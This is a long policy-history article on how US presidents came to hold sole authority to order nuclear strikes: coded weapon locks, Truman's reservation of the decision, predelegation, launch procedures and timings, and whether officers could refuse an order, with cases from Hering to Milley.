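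The change in 1977 came from an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, each working more frequent shifts, and proposed to let one officer sleep while the other watched. (Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules.) To compensate for having only one officer awake, the command moved the code elsewhere.

Today the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching the missiles, according to Wiese.

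### Submarines without an outside code

The Navy's ballistic missile submarines had no equivalent external control until 1997, when the Navy fitted its Trident submarines with a coded control device. Since then, a crew has needed information from outside the submarine to launch. For more than three decades before that, no lock with a code held ashore would have stopped officers who all agreed to launch without an order.

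The Navy had a practical reason to resist such a lock. A submerged submarine is hard to reach, and Elliott explains that the low radio frequencies that penetrate seawater carry only a few bits per second. The Navy relied instead on the number of people needed for a launch. Besides the officers who must take part, much of the crew has to bring the submarine to the right depth and speed. Writing in 2005, Elliott still says that a crew could in theory conspire to launch because, strictly speaking, it needs no outside code, but that fits the arrangement before 1997 better than the one after it.

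### Control moves upward

By the end of the 1990s, allied pilots, missile crews and submarine captains had lost some ability to use nuclear weapons on their own. That ability passed to the command centers that keep the codes, whose staff may release them only on a valid order. The locks thus helped physically enforce the president's sole authority to order nuclear use, which the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024, according to Knight-Boyle.

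The locks also gave presidents more freedom of action. Elliott argues that they made it easier to station weapons abroad, because Washington could keep control of the weapons by restricting who had the codes. Kennedy's pause in sending weapons to the allies fits this argument. He doubted American control of the weapons and meant to resume sending them once locks were on the way.

None of these locks restrains the president. To do so, a lock would need a code that is partly held by someone else who is entitled to withhold it (engineers can split a digital key in this way). The Thor missiles came closest, because an American president could not have launched them without the British government. British officers held the other key, and the president could not dismiss British ministers. That limit applied to only 60 missiles, and Britain had retired the last of them by August 1963.

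## How the decision came to rest with the president, and how an order is given

American presidents did not at first have sole authority over nuclear weapons. A cabinet secretary and a general approved the written order to bomb Hiroshima, and an agreement then in force also required Britain's consent. President Harry Truman reserved the decision for himself the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when he wanted to stop the next bomb.

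### The bombing order of July 1945

General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, asked for a draft order on July 22, 1945, while he was with Truman at the Potsdam Conference in Germany. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wrote the draft. Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it, and on July 25 Marshall's deputy, Thomas Handy, sent it to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the Army's strategic air forces.

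In the War Department's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945), Handy directed Spaatz's crews to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about August 3. They were to drop more bombs on the same cities as soon as the project staff had them ready. So nobody in Washington had to make a new decision before the second bomb fell on Nagasaki on August 9, and a third could have followed under the same order.

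Accounts differ on Truman's role in the atomic bombings. The Department of Energy, in *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*, assumes that he gave the ultimate authorization. Groves later called Truman's part "one of noninterference". According to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a documented history on Wellerstein's research website The President and the Bomb, Truman agreed informally to plans already under way, approved nothing in writing, and may not have understood that the two bombs would fall so soon after each other.

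Wellerstein had earlier written on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Truman saw the order and could have vetoed it, although the military did not need his approval. In a later interview with Will Thomas for the American Institute of Physics, he said Truman's Potsdam journal had persuaded him that nobody had briefed the president in detail. A letter that Knight-Boyle quotes supports the later view. On July 31 Stimson wrote to Truman that the bomb might be dropped as early as the next day, and that he had learned this only the day before, so it seems that neither man was choosing the date.

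Stimson controlled only the list of targets. He insisted on removing Kyoto, over Groves's objection that choosing targets was the military's business, and he took the matter to Truman and won. So a civilian had overruled the generals about the bomb before Hiroshima, but the secretary of war, rather than the president, had pressed the point.

### Marshall's note of August 10

In an August 10 memo to Marshall, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Groves wrote that he had expected to have the next bomb after August 24 but now thought the crews could drop it in the first suitable weather after August 17 or 18. Marshall replied by hand on the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President."

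Early that morning, Japan had offered to surrender. Truman told his cabinet that the war would go on at its present intensity, but without more atomic bombs. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

Marshall's note reversed the July order, under which atomic bombing would continue unless someone in Washington intervened. From August 10, no bomb would be dropped unless Truman ordered it. He took this power to order atomic attacks because he wanted to stop them.

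### Britain's lost veto

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, in which the two governments promised not to use the bomb against a third party "without each other's consent". This two-party consent requirement applied at the highest level of government and covered every atomic weapon the United States had.

By early 1946 officials had weakened the promise to one of "prior consultation". Knight-Boyle holds that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 voided the agreement by ending nuclear cooperation with Britain. The President and the Bomb dates its end to January 1948, when a new arrangement among the United States, Britain and Canada declared it "null and of no effect". The later date seems right for the legal text, since the governments would have had little reason to cancel an agreement they thought was already void. In practice, Britain had lost its influence well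 before then.

In December 1950, Prime Minister Clement Attlee tried to regain some of Britain's say over the use of the bomb. Truman had just told reporters that its use in Korea was under active consideration, and American bombers and bomb casings were arriving at British bases. Attlee asked for a written promise of consultation. Truman would say only that he hoped never to use the bomb and wished to keep the prime minister informed of developments. A State Department paper the following April explained the refusal by stating that commitments to others should "in no way" limit the president's authority to order atomic attacks.

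Later presidents agreed to stronger wording about consulting allies but gave them very little real say. In 1952 the Truman administration agreed that the use of British bases in an emergency would be a joint decision, with the qualification "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Eisenhower's officials used similar language in the Murphy–Dean Agreement of 1958. In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they intended to consult them "if time permits", and the president would judge whether it did. Britain's keys to the Thor missiles were a stronger check because they worked whether or not the president thought there was time to consult.

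### Custody and the "dashing lieutenant colonel"

In the summer of 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred atomic weapons from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members were appointed by the president. The president could direct the commission to hand weapons over to the military for whatever use he thought national defense required. The act contained no rule about who could order an attack, but the military could not use the bombs until the president released them from civilian custody, so he in effect controlled their use.

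It was also the only physical control available. The coded locks were more than a decade away, and anyone who held a complete bomb could set it off.

The military disliked this arrangement and objected more strongly after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948. Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who thought an atomic war with the Soviet Union was inevitable, wanted the armed forces to hold the weapons. On July 15 he raised the question with Truman, who replied that he did not propose to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. Six days later Truman heard both sides at a formal meeting and refused again. He said the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people.

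Truman never let the armed forces hold more than nine complete weapons, which he sent to Guam from 1951. Custody then passed quickly to the military. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the stockpile had grown to more than 18,000 weapons, and the military held about 90 percent of them. One reason was that engineers had begun to seal the nuclear core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer store the core separately. Another was that commanders expected to have very little time to get ready.

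By then the military had most of the weapons, and Kennedy had not yet ordered locks for them, so the president's control depended mostly on orders and discipline. Truman had tried to avoid this situation.

### How the policy came to be written down

For three years after Hiroshima, no document stated who would decide on atomic war. In early 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning what became Strategic Air Command, supposed that someone at a very high level, "probably" the president, would set the targets and times. In May 1948 Army Secretary Kenneth Royall asked who would decide. He suggested that the decision might rest with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acting on their own initiative, or be reserved for the president or some other official. State Department staff replied that nobody had ever formally asked them.

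Royall worried that the military assumed it would use atomic weapons in the next war while some officials had moral doubts, according to an excerpt in CrimeReads from a book by Wellerstein. He also worried about delay if the Soviet Union attacked suddenly, so he wanted the responsibility to be clear.

The National Security Council responded with a report known as NSC-30, whose conclusions it adopted on September 16, 1948. Most of the report concerns whether to decide in advance for or against using atomic weapons, and the council declined to do either. Its staff argued that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war, and that any hint of restraint might encourage Soviet aggression. The report directed the military to plan for atomic war, and its conclusions left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required".

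The report gives little reason for choosing the president. It does not compare him with the Joint Chiefs or the other possible deciders Royall had mentioned, and it does not consider requiring two officials to agree. It seems to record what Truman's conduct had already established. Kennedy said much the same in 1962, when he told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision and that "history had given him this power".

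In September 1952 Truman approved a memorandum that set out a chain of command for atomic weapons, perhaps for the first time. The president would authorize the secretary of defense to use them, under whatever conditions the president specified. The memorandum gave the secretary no power to refuse the order, but his place in the chain may be one source of the common belief that he must agree to a launch.

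### Predelegation and its narrowing

Eisenhower kept the principle that all authority came from the president, but delegated some of it to commanders in advance. He used this practice, called predelegation, because the United States had almost no early warning in the mid-1950s and no quick way to send a president's order to distant forces. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, he asked whether a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would not use every weapon he had.

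That April Eisenhower authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He approved broader guidelines in 1957 and detailed instructions to senior commanders in 1959. Kennedy left these in force, and Johnson approved an essentially similar set in March 1964. The National Security Archive has published a summary that the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote for Johnson that September. The freedom it describes depended on the target and on where the attack took place:

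- Against incoming bombers, or submarines about to fire on the United States, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president. The explosions would take place in the upper atmosphere or at sea, and Eisenhower considered that "a very much less serious matter".
- If Soviet forces attacked the United States itself, a commander had to make every effort to reach the president or a successor, so far as this was consistent with preserving his command. If the president could not be reached, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory.
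- If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas, the commander again had to try to reach the president. Failing that, or to avert a catastrophic defeat, he could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not against Soviet territory.

Eisenhower also did not want senior commanders to pass the authority on to subordinates, such as the general in charge of an army in Europe, without specific presidential approval.

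The public knew none of this, and when the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised the subject during the 1964 campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

The main danger, as Bundy had warned Kennedy in January 1961, was that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The size of the response was a second danger. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes standing orders, code-named Furtherance, that applied if the president died or disappeared during an attack. They called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, and even if the attack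 was accidental or used only conventional weapons.

Johnson's advisers asked him to change the orders on October 14, 1968. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record three recommendations: commanders would be able to make a limited response against one country instead of both, they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, and they would receive two documents of instructions instead of one. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous," and the military chiefs present concurred. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

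The new orders still let commanders act if the president was dead, but reduced what a mistaken commander could do. This was probably easier to agree on than taking the authority away, because without it a Soviet strike on Washington might have left nobody able to respond.

The last known formal predelegation ended in 1992, according to Knight-Boyle. It had allowed the head of the US–Canadian air defense command to use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend either country's territory, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better communications and warning had also reduced those benefits.

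Burr was more cautious in 2012, when he wrote that the public record did not show whether some form of predelegation survived. His caution still seems justified, because official statements that the president has sole authority do not rule out predelegation. A commander acting on predelegated authority would still be using the president's authority.

Burr suggests that plans to keep a line of successors alive may have replaced it. In *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*, Burr (2025) describes one visible part of such plans. A military aide carrying a briefcase for giving nuclear orders has traveled with presidents since the late 1950s and with vice presidents since the late 1970s. When Vice President Mike Pence fled the mob in the Capitol on January 6, 2021, a Coast Guard officer followed him with the case. Having a successor protects against the loss of the president without adding a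 second person to the decision, because only one of them holds the authority at any time.

### From preventing use to allowing fast use

Truman wanted to be the only person who could order an atomic attack because he feared that others would order one too readily. Speed was hardly a factor, since Strategic Air Command then planned on 40 to 45 days to get ready for war. By 1957 it expected to need two hours, and in the 1960s solid-fueled missiles cut the time to minutes. By then the Soviet Union could also attack with little warning. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority* cites the fear of a sudden Soviet attack with thousands of warheads as part of the reason the decision came to rest with the president alone.

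Today's defenders of sole authority therefore rely mainly on speed. The Congressional Research Service quotes General Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, describing the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness". Royall was already worried about delay in 1948, but Truman's reason was different, and the two reasons have very different implications for requiring a second person's consent.

Truman wanted to keep the decision away from the generals. Requiring both the president and another civilian to agree would do this as well as sole authority does, and perhaps better. It would conflict only with the later aim of responding quickly. The original reason for giving the president control is therefore not an argument against adding a second person.

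The locks also changed the argument, since Truman's lieutenant colonel can no longer use a weapon just because he has it. Codes and crews now provide most of the safeguard Truman wanted, and that safeguard would still work if the law required the president to get somebody's agreement.

### The legal basis claimed today

The clearest support for sole authority comes from policy. NSC-30 gave the decision to the president, and later directives have repeated the rule. But such a policy binds officials below the president, and the president can replace it.

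Sole presidential authority has less basis in statute than presidents have claimed. In November 1950 the Truman White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorize the use of the atomic bomb. *The President and the Bomb* considers this wrong, because no statute regulated the authority to use the weapons. The White House was presumably stretching a clause in the Atomic Energy Act that let the president release the weapons to the military.

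Officials now most often defend sole authority on constitutional grounds. The Congressional Research Service describes it as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. According to The President and the Bomb, this argument appeared only some time after Truman had established the practice, so nobody deduced sole authority from the Constitution in 1945. The argument may still be right, since a power can exist before anybody names its source. But the commander-in-chief clause was also in force when Roosevelt promised not to use the bomb without British consent, so a president can evidently accept such a limit voluntarily. It is harder to say whether Congress could impose one.

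Lawyers also disagree about whether first use is legal. The Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to it except the laws of armed conflict, which require an attack to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish military targets from civilians. Knight-Boyle sees considerable ambiguity when Congress has not declared war. Under declared policy, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances to defend vital interests, but the president decides what counts as extreme.

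### When the military wakes the president

In his Senate testimony, Feaver distinguished possible launches in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military (Duke Today, 2017). The designers of the command system had the first kind in mind.

The first warning of an attack comes from satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large missile's engines almost as soon as it takes off. Ground stations pass the data to the air defense command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska and the war room in the Pentagon, where teams judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can then confirm the warning, about ten minutes after launch for a long-range missile. The military wants both kinds of sensor because they work on different physical principles and are unlikely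 to make the same mistake. The president could still give an order before the radar data arrived.

Kehler described to Knight-Boyle a conference that starts with duty officers and adds more senior people as the warning becomes more serious, until someone asks for the president. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the officer running the war room would probably bring in the president at once. The president might join from the bunker under the White House, an aircraft or a car. If he wants to discuss striking back, the officer in the war room opens a formal decision conference for choosing an option, authenticating the order and sending it.

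The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options, which are in a "black book" inside the aide's briefcase, known as the football. President Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense for a quick decision, and the military reduced them to a simpler list that one former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu.

Many people help prepare that menu months or years before a crisis, and their work is the closest thing in the system to a second opinion. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more specific instructions, and planners match weapons to targets. Lawyers check the plans against the laws of armed conflict, and Strategic Command keeps them up to date, for example by removing a Russian silo that Russia has dismantled.

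The president can also reject the whole menu. He can wait to see whether the attack is real, or ask for a new plan, which Strategic Command can prepare fairly quickly if it involves only a few weapons. Lawyers at Strategic Command and the Pentagon would still review it, though faster than usual. Planning a new strike with hundreds of weapons against entirely new objectives would take too long.

To give the order, the president proves his identity by reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The National Security Agency reportedly generates a new code every day. Some presidents keep the card on their person. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his card, and the FBI later found it in a trash can. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes, which were missing for months.

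Once the code matches, the war room turns the order into the emergency action message and sends it to the crews. If an attack has destroyed the war room, an aircraft or another command center can do this. The reported times are short, though they come from outside analysts and former officials.

| Stage | Reported time |
|---|---|
| President considers the options and decides | Less than 10 minutes |
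| War room prepares and sends the message | As little as 1 minute |
| Land-based missiles leave their silos | As little as 2 minutes after crews receive the order |
| Submarine missiles are ready to fire | About 15 minutes after the order arrives |

David Wright, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives somewhat shorter times for the crews, 60 seconds on land and 12 minutes on a submarine.

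The first figure follows roughly from the others. If a missile from Russia takes 30 minutes to arrive, radars confirm it after ten, and sending the order and launching take three, 17 minutes remain. Much of that time goes to assessing the warning, finding the president and explaining the options. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes 15 minutes, only 12 remain for everything else, including the first detection.

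These sums assume that the president wants to launch before the enemy warheads land, but he could wait. American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, and they need about 15 minutes to fire, so a quick order makes little difference to them. Speed matters for the missiles in silos and, as the Congressional Research Service stresses, for the command system itself, which an attack might damage so badly that no order got through. Dumbacher points out that current policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack and retaliate afterward, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. The ten-minute limit is therefore partly a choice, though a president who heard that hundreds of warheads were coming might not feel free to wait.

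At no point in all this does anyone else have to agree. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command may argue against a strike, if they are on the call and the president lets them speak. General John Hyten told senators at a confirmation hearing that his job as head of Strategic Command would be to give advice, and that the authority to order a launch was the president's. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) adds that the courts cannot lawfully stop the order either. (Officers do have a duty to refuse an order that is itself unlawful.)

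### When the president wakes the military

In Feaver's other scenario, there is no warning of an attack, and the president calls the war room to order a nuclear strike. The formal steps are the same. The president still proves his identity with the card, the war room writes the message, and the crews turn their keys without knowing why.

Here, by contrast, nobody is short of time, and Kehler expects the officers in the war room to use that time to ask questions and call senior officials into a conference. He told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking his own operations center why the president was waking him to talk about nuclear weapons. He would then have wanted to know whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. Without such an "entering argument", as he calls it, he thinks the officer should tell the president that the military needs more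 information. Feaver likewise told the senators that such questions would slow the process down.

Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear planning for the Joint Chiefs, is similarly confident. "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it," he told Knight-Boyle. Kehler and Weaver may well be right about how officers would behave, but no rule gives the people asking the questions a vote. A president who answered badly, or declined to answer, would still have sole authority. The delay would give advisers time to change the president's mind, time they might not have if the country were under attack.

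Both scenarios are also simpler than many real crises would be. Kehler thinks first use is most likely in a confrontation with a nuclear-armed country or a regional war that has grown beyond what anybody expected. Weaver does not worry much about a president who becomes irrational when there is no crisis, but he told Knight-Boyle that there is far less protection against "the president being erratic in a war". Even if the president started the conversation in such a crisis, everyone on the call would already know why nuclear weapons were being considered, and the president could much more easily answer the questions that Kehler relies on.

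## Refusal by subordinates as a check on the president

If officers question the president about an unprompted launch order and get bad answers, their only remaining option is to refuse it. People who defend sole authority often point to this possibility. Officers have a legal duty to refuse some orders, but it covers fewer orders than many people assume, and few officers are in a position to act on it.

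### What the law requires

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. According to Knight-Boyle, the penalties for refusing a lawful order include up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Kehler, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, has described the duty as following orders that are legal and "have come from competent authority". The code on the president's card establishes that an order comes from competent authority, but not that it is legal.

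Officers presume that an order from a competent superior is legal, as Feaver told the senators in 2017, so doubt alone does not justify a refusal. Refusing is also riskier than obeying, because a court-martial can punish an officer who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful, while an officer who obeys an unlawful order can at least point to the presumption of legality.

Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must serve a genuine military purpose (necessity) and aim at military targets, not civilians (distinction). The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive compared with what the strike would achieve (proportionality). Weaver told Knight-Boyle that he considered a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians proportionate if it saved 170 million American civilians.

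He added that somebody would have to show a lawyer that the strike would really save them. That condition matters a great deal. On a crude count of expected lives, the strike would come out ahead even with a 5 percent chance of success, because 5 percent of 170 million is 8.5 million. A president could easily argue for a 5 percent chance, but showing that the strike would work is far harder, and there might be only minutes to do it.

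Kehler's questions about extreme circumstances and vital interests come from declared policy. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, points out in *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* (Executive Functions, 2026) that this policy is a statement of intent, not a binding legal restriction. If the answers were no, Kehler would have had a good reason to delay, but that alone would not make the order unlawful.

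The law also has no test of the president's sanity or judgment, so a strike ordered in a rage might still be lawful. An officer who thought an order lawful but disastrous would have no legal ground for refusing it.

### Who could judge an order

The general or admiral running the Pentagon war room and the head of Strategic Command are the officers best placed to judge whether a launch order is lawful, because both see the warning data and could question the president. The launch crews have almost no context for the order and must trust that people above them have already asked whether it is lawful.

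Refusal would also have more effect at the top of the chain of command, because if the war room does not send the message, no crew has an order to act on. As Goldsmith and Bob Bauer wrote in their book *After Trump*, any one of the people between the president and the weapon could refuse to obey, but a lone missile officer who refused would not stop even one squadron.

The president might be able to get around a refusal in the war room by giving the order to a backup command center.

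Senior officers are also likely to try to change an order before refusing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. Persuading the president to hit a missile base instead of a city matters, but a nuclear strike still takes place.

### Strike options that lawyers have already cleared

The president normally chooses from the options in the black book. Lawyers have reviewed these options, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense have helped approve them. This vetting should make an unlawful strike less likely, but it also makes refusal harder, because an officer who called one of the options unlawful would be contradicting the military's own lawyers.

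The officer might still be right. Lawyers can check well in advance whether a plan aims at military targets, but they can't fully check necessity, because it depends on what is happening when the president gives the order. Proportionality also depends partly on the circumstances at that moment. In Weaver's example, the 7 million deaths are acceptable only if the strike prevents a much larger number. The same plan could be lawful during a Russian attack and plainly unlawful in peacetime.

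So an officer who refused a cleared option would usually have to argue that the circumstances made it illegal. That would be easy if there were no crisis, but in a war the president could cite intelligence or diplomatic messages that the officer had not seen, and the presumption of legality would favor the president.

Subordinates could more easily resist a strike the president invented on the spot, because it would still need planning and legal review. A president who wanted to avoid objections would therefore do better to choose a prepared strike from the book.

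### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training in California to be a Minuteman launch officer. After class, he privately asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He assumed that some check existed to stop one man from ordering a nuclear attack on a whim, according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*.

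The Air Force removed Hering from the course. He appealed to a board of inquiry, where the Air Force said he had no "need to know" how to tell whether a launch order was lawful. Hering said he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He had expected promotion to lieutenant colonel, but the board recommended his discharge and his career ended in 1975. He became a long-haul truck driver and later a counselor, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

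The evidence for this case is strong. The New York Times reported the board's recommendation in January 1975, and Hering has told the story himself, though the Slate article is by an admirer, Ron Rosenbaum, who dedicated a book to Hering. Hering and the Air Force disagree about whether he set conditions on turning his key. General Russell Dougherty, who led Strategic Air Command from 1974, said that he had. Hering replied that he had always been committed to following orders and had wanted to know what checks existed above him.

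Hering's experience shows that the Air Force did not want launch officers judging whether an order was lawful. That attitude makes the duty to refuse almost useless in practice in a launch center, and Hering's fate probably discouraged other trainees from asking similar questions. He never refused an order, so his experience doesn't show what would happen to somebody who did.

Decades later Hering told Rosenbaum that he had felt shame about the episode but would ask the question again. He wanted strict checks at every level, especially on pre-emptive strikes, which are also the strikes most likely to allow time for a check.

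### What Schlesinger may have told the generals

The most famous story of resistance by officials senior to the launch crews dates from August 1974, when Watergate was ending Richard Nixon's presidency. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly took precautions in case Nixon gave an irrational order. The Washington Post carried the story on August 22, about two weeks after Nixon resigned. Pearls and Irritations, an Australian policy website, quotes the Post as reporting that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had "kept a close watch" for orders that bypassed the normal chain of command to reach military units. The quoted passage does not mention nuclear weapons.

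Other versions go further, but they differ on what Schlesinger said. In one that Goldsmith cites, Schlesinger told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to check with him before carrying out any military order from Nixon. In another, he told commanders to check a nuclear launch order with either him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Rosenbaum writes in Slate that Schlesinger asked to be told about any "unusual orders". Knight-Boyle states the Kissinger version as fact, while Goldsmith says the historical record remains contested, which is the safer description.

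These versions describe very different acts. Watching for orders that bypass the chain of command is an ordinary part of a defense secretary's job. Telling commanders to hold a president's nuclear order until a cabinet member approved it would have made the order depend on a second person's consent, which no law or policy required.

The historian Gil Troy suspects that Schlesinger leaked the story to the Post himself, which would make him both its main source and its hero. According to History News Network, no evidence has emerged, apart from Schlesinger's remarks, that Nixon or his staff considered using the military to save his presidency. Schlesinger probably did say something to the generals, but the evidence that he put himself into the nuclear launch procedure is weak.

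It is also unclear whether such an instruction would have worked. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in the launch chain would not have been obliged to follow it. An officer in the war room with an authenticated order from Nixon would have had to choose between the president and the secretary of defense. If he had chosen the president, the launch message could have gone out before Schlesinger heard about it.

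### Milley in January 2021

After the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi spoke to General Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about Donald Trump's nuclear authority. Milley reviewed the launch procedures with officers in the nuclear command system and told them to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. He also called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that the United States was not planning an attack.

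These actions are much better documented than Schlesinger's, because Milley publicly defended both the calls and the review before the House Armed Services Committee that September. People disagreed about his intent. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa wrote in a book that he knew he was "pulling a Schlesinger", and some Republicans accused him of insubordination or even treason. According to an opinion article in The Japan Times (2021), it was unclear whether he had tried to take control away from civilians or had only asked officers to keep him informed.

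Milley said that he was in the chain of communication and not in the chain of command, which supports the second reading. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since claiming a veto would have meant admitting serious misconduct. But his account also fits the chairman's normal role in a launch conference.

If Milley's account is right, his instruction made it more likely that one senior adviser would be on the call. That was useful, given how often advisers had missed emergency conferences, but Trump could still have listened to Milley and ordered the strike, because the instruction gave no one the power to stop an order.

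### The story about General Caine

A story of an outright refusal spread in April 2026, during the US war with Iran. Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, said on a podcast that Trump had wanted to use the nuclear codes at an emergency White House meeting on April 18, and that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had stood up and said no. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that Johnson called this a "report" on the podcast but soon afterward wrote on his blog that he had no confirmation of it.

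According to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*, Newsweek found no corroborating evidence, and a White House spokesperson told the magazine that the claim was false. The denial is weak evidence, since a White House would probably deny such a story even if it were true. A stronger reason for doubt is that the story seems to come from one man who could not confirm it. Snopes, a fact-checking site, also traced it to the podcast and said Johnson had spread false claims before.

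Johnson also got the procedure wrong. He said that Caine had invoked his privilege as "head of the military, so to speak", but the chairman has no power to block a launch order. The president already has the code card and does not need a general's permission to use it. Caine could have argued against a nuclear strike, as any adviser may, but nobody has produced good evidence that the subject came up.

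### Predictions about what officers would do

None of these episodes involved someone refusing a presidential launch order. Predictions about refusal therefore rest on the judgment of people who know the system, and those people disagree.

Kehler and Weaver are the most reassuring. Kehler called a president starting a nuclear war for no reason "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". He told Knight-Boyle in 2025 that he could not imagine officers going along with an illegal order, though he granted it was theoretically possible. *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise rejected the idea that presidents can use nuclear weapons however they personally want, and judged the risk relatively low in the days after the Capitol attack.

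Kehler's opinion deserves weight because he led Strategic Command, but he left that job in 2013. Presidents choose the commander and can replace one they find difficult. Kehler's prediction that officers would ask questions is more convincing than his prediction of what they would do if the president insisted.

Goldsmith argued in Executive Functions that neither lawyers nor officers would now stop an order. Trump had told the New York Times in January 2026 that the only limits on his global power were his own morality and his own mind, and Goldsmith feared that this was true of the use of nuclear weapons in Iran. He thought most international lawyers would consider most or all nuclear strikes in that war illegal, but he did not expect their opinion to matter, because the administration was organized to approve whatever the president decided.

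His main example was Trump's claim that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted that claim without questioning it and relied on it to uphold American attacks on boats. If government lawyers treated a claim about Iran the same way, an officer who wanted to refuse would have to dispute both the president's facts and the lawyers' conclusion.

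The example is good evidence about the lawyers but weaker evidence about the officers. For the officers, Goldsmith relied mainly on the design of the command system, which prioritizes authentication and speed and is not meant to check an irrational order. Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog also argues that the system exists to enable the president's power, not to restrict it. People in such a system might still refuse, but they would be acting against their training and without a procedure designed to help them.

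The two sides are partly talking about different situations. Kehler's most confident statements concern an order that arrives without warning or explanation. Goldsmith was writing about a war already in progress, in which the president had told Congress that strikes were protecting vital national interests. Weaver agrees that protection against an erratic president is much weaker in wartime. Officers who might well stop an unexpected, unexplained order might therefore carry out an equally reckless one during a war.

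In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (May 2026), Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies judgments of risk, and Rose McDermott, a political scientist, called on Congress and senior officials to act as a check during the Iran war. They argued that Trump showed many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to unwise nuclear use. They probably would not have made this appeal if they had trusted the existing duty to refuse.

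### Relying on disobedience

The political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman object to relying on refusal at all. In a passage quoted by Knight-Boyle, they argue that military disobedience without clear legal backing is "unreliable" and likely to have bad constitutional and policy effects. They want the law to require officials to certify a first-use order.

Refusal by subordinates is an unreliable check partly because, without a consent requirement, a president may be able to dismiss an officer who refuses and give the order to the next, until one obeys. Suppose that each senior officer has a 90 percent chance of refusing a given order, independently of the others. If the president could try five in turn, the order would be stopped only if all five refused, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

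The officers' decisions would not be independent, because the first refusal might give the others courage, or the first dismissal might frighten them. Replacing those who refuse can work, as it did in October 1973 when Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order the same evening. Replacing officers takes time, so it would be harder during a missile attack than before a first strike, when refusal matters most.

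The constitutional objection is that praising officers for disobedience could encourage more of it. A general has a legal duty to block a president's order that breaks the law of armed conflict. But a general who blocks a lawful order because the president seems unfit is replacing an elected civilian's judgment with a soldier's, and another general might do the same over an ordinary military decision. Even people who would be grateful for the first such refusal might not want officers to make a habit of it.

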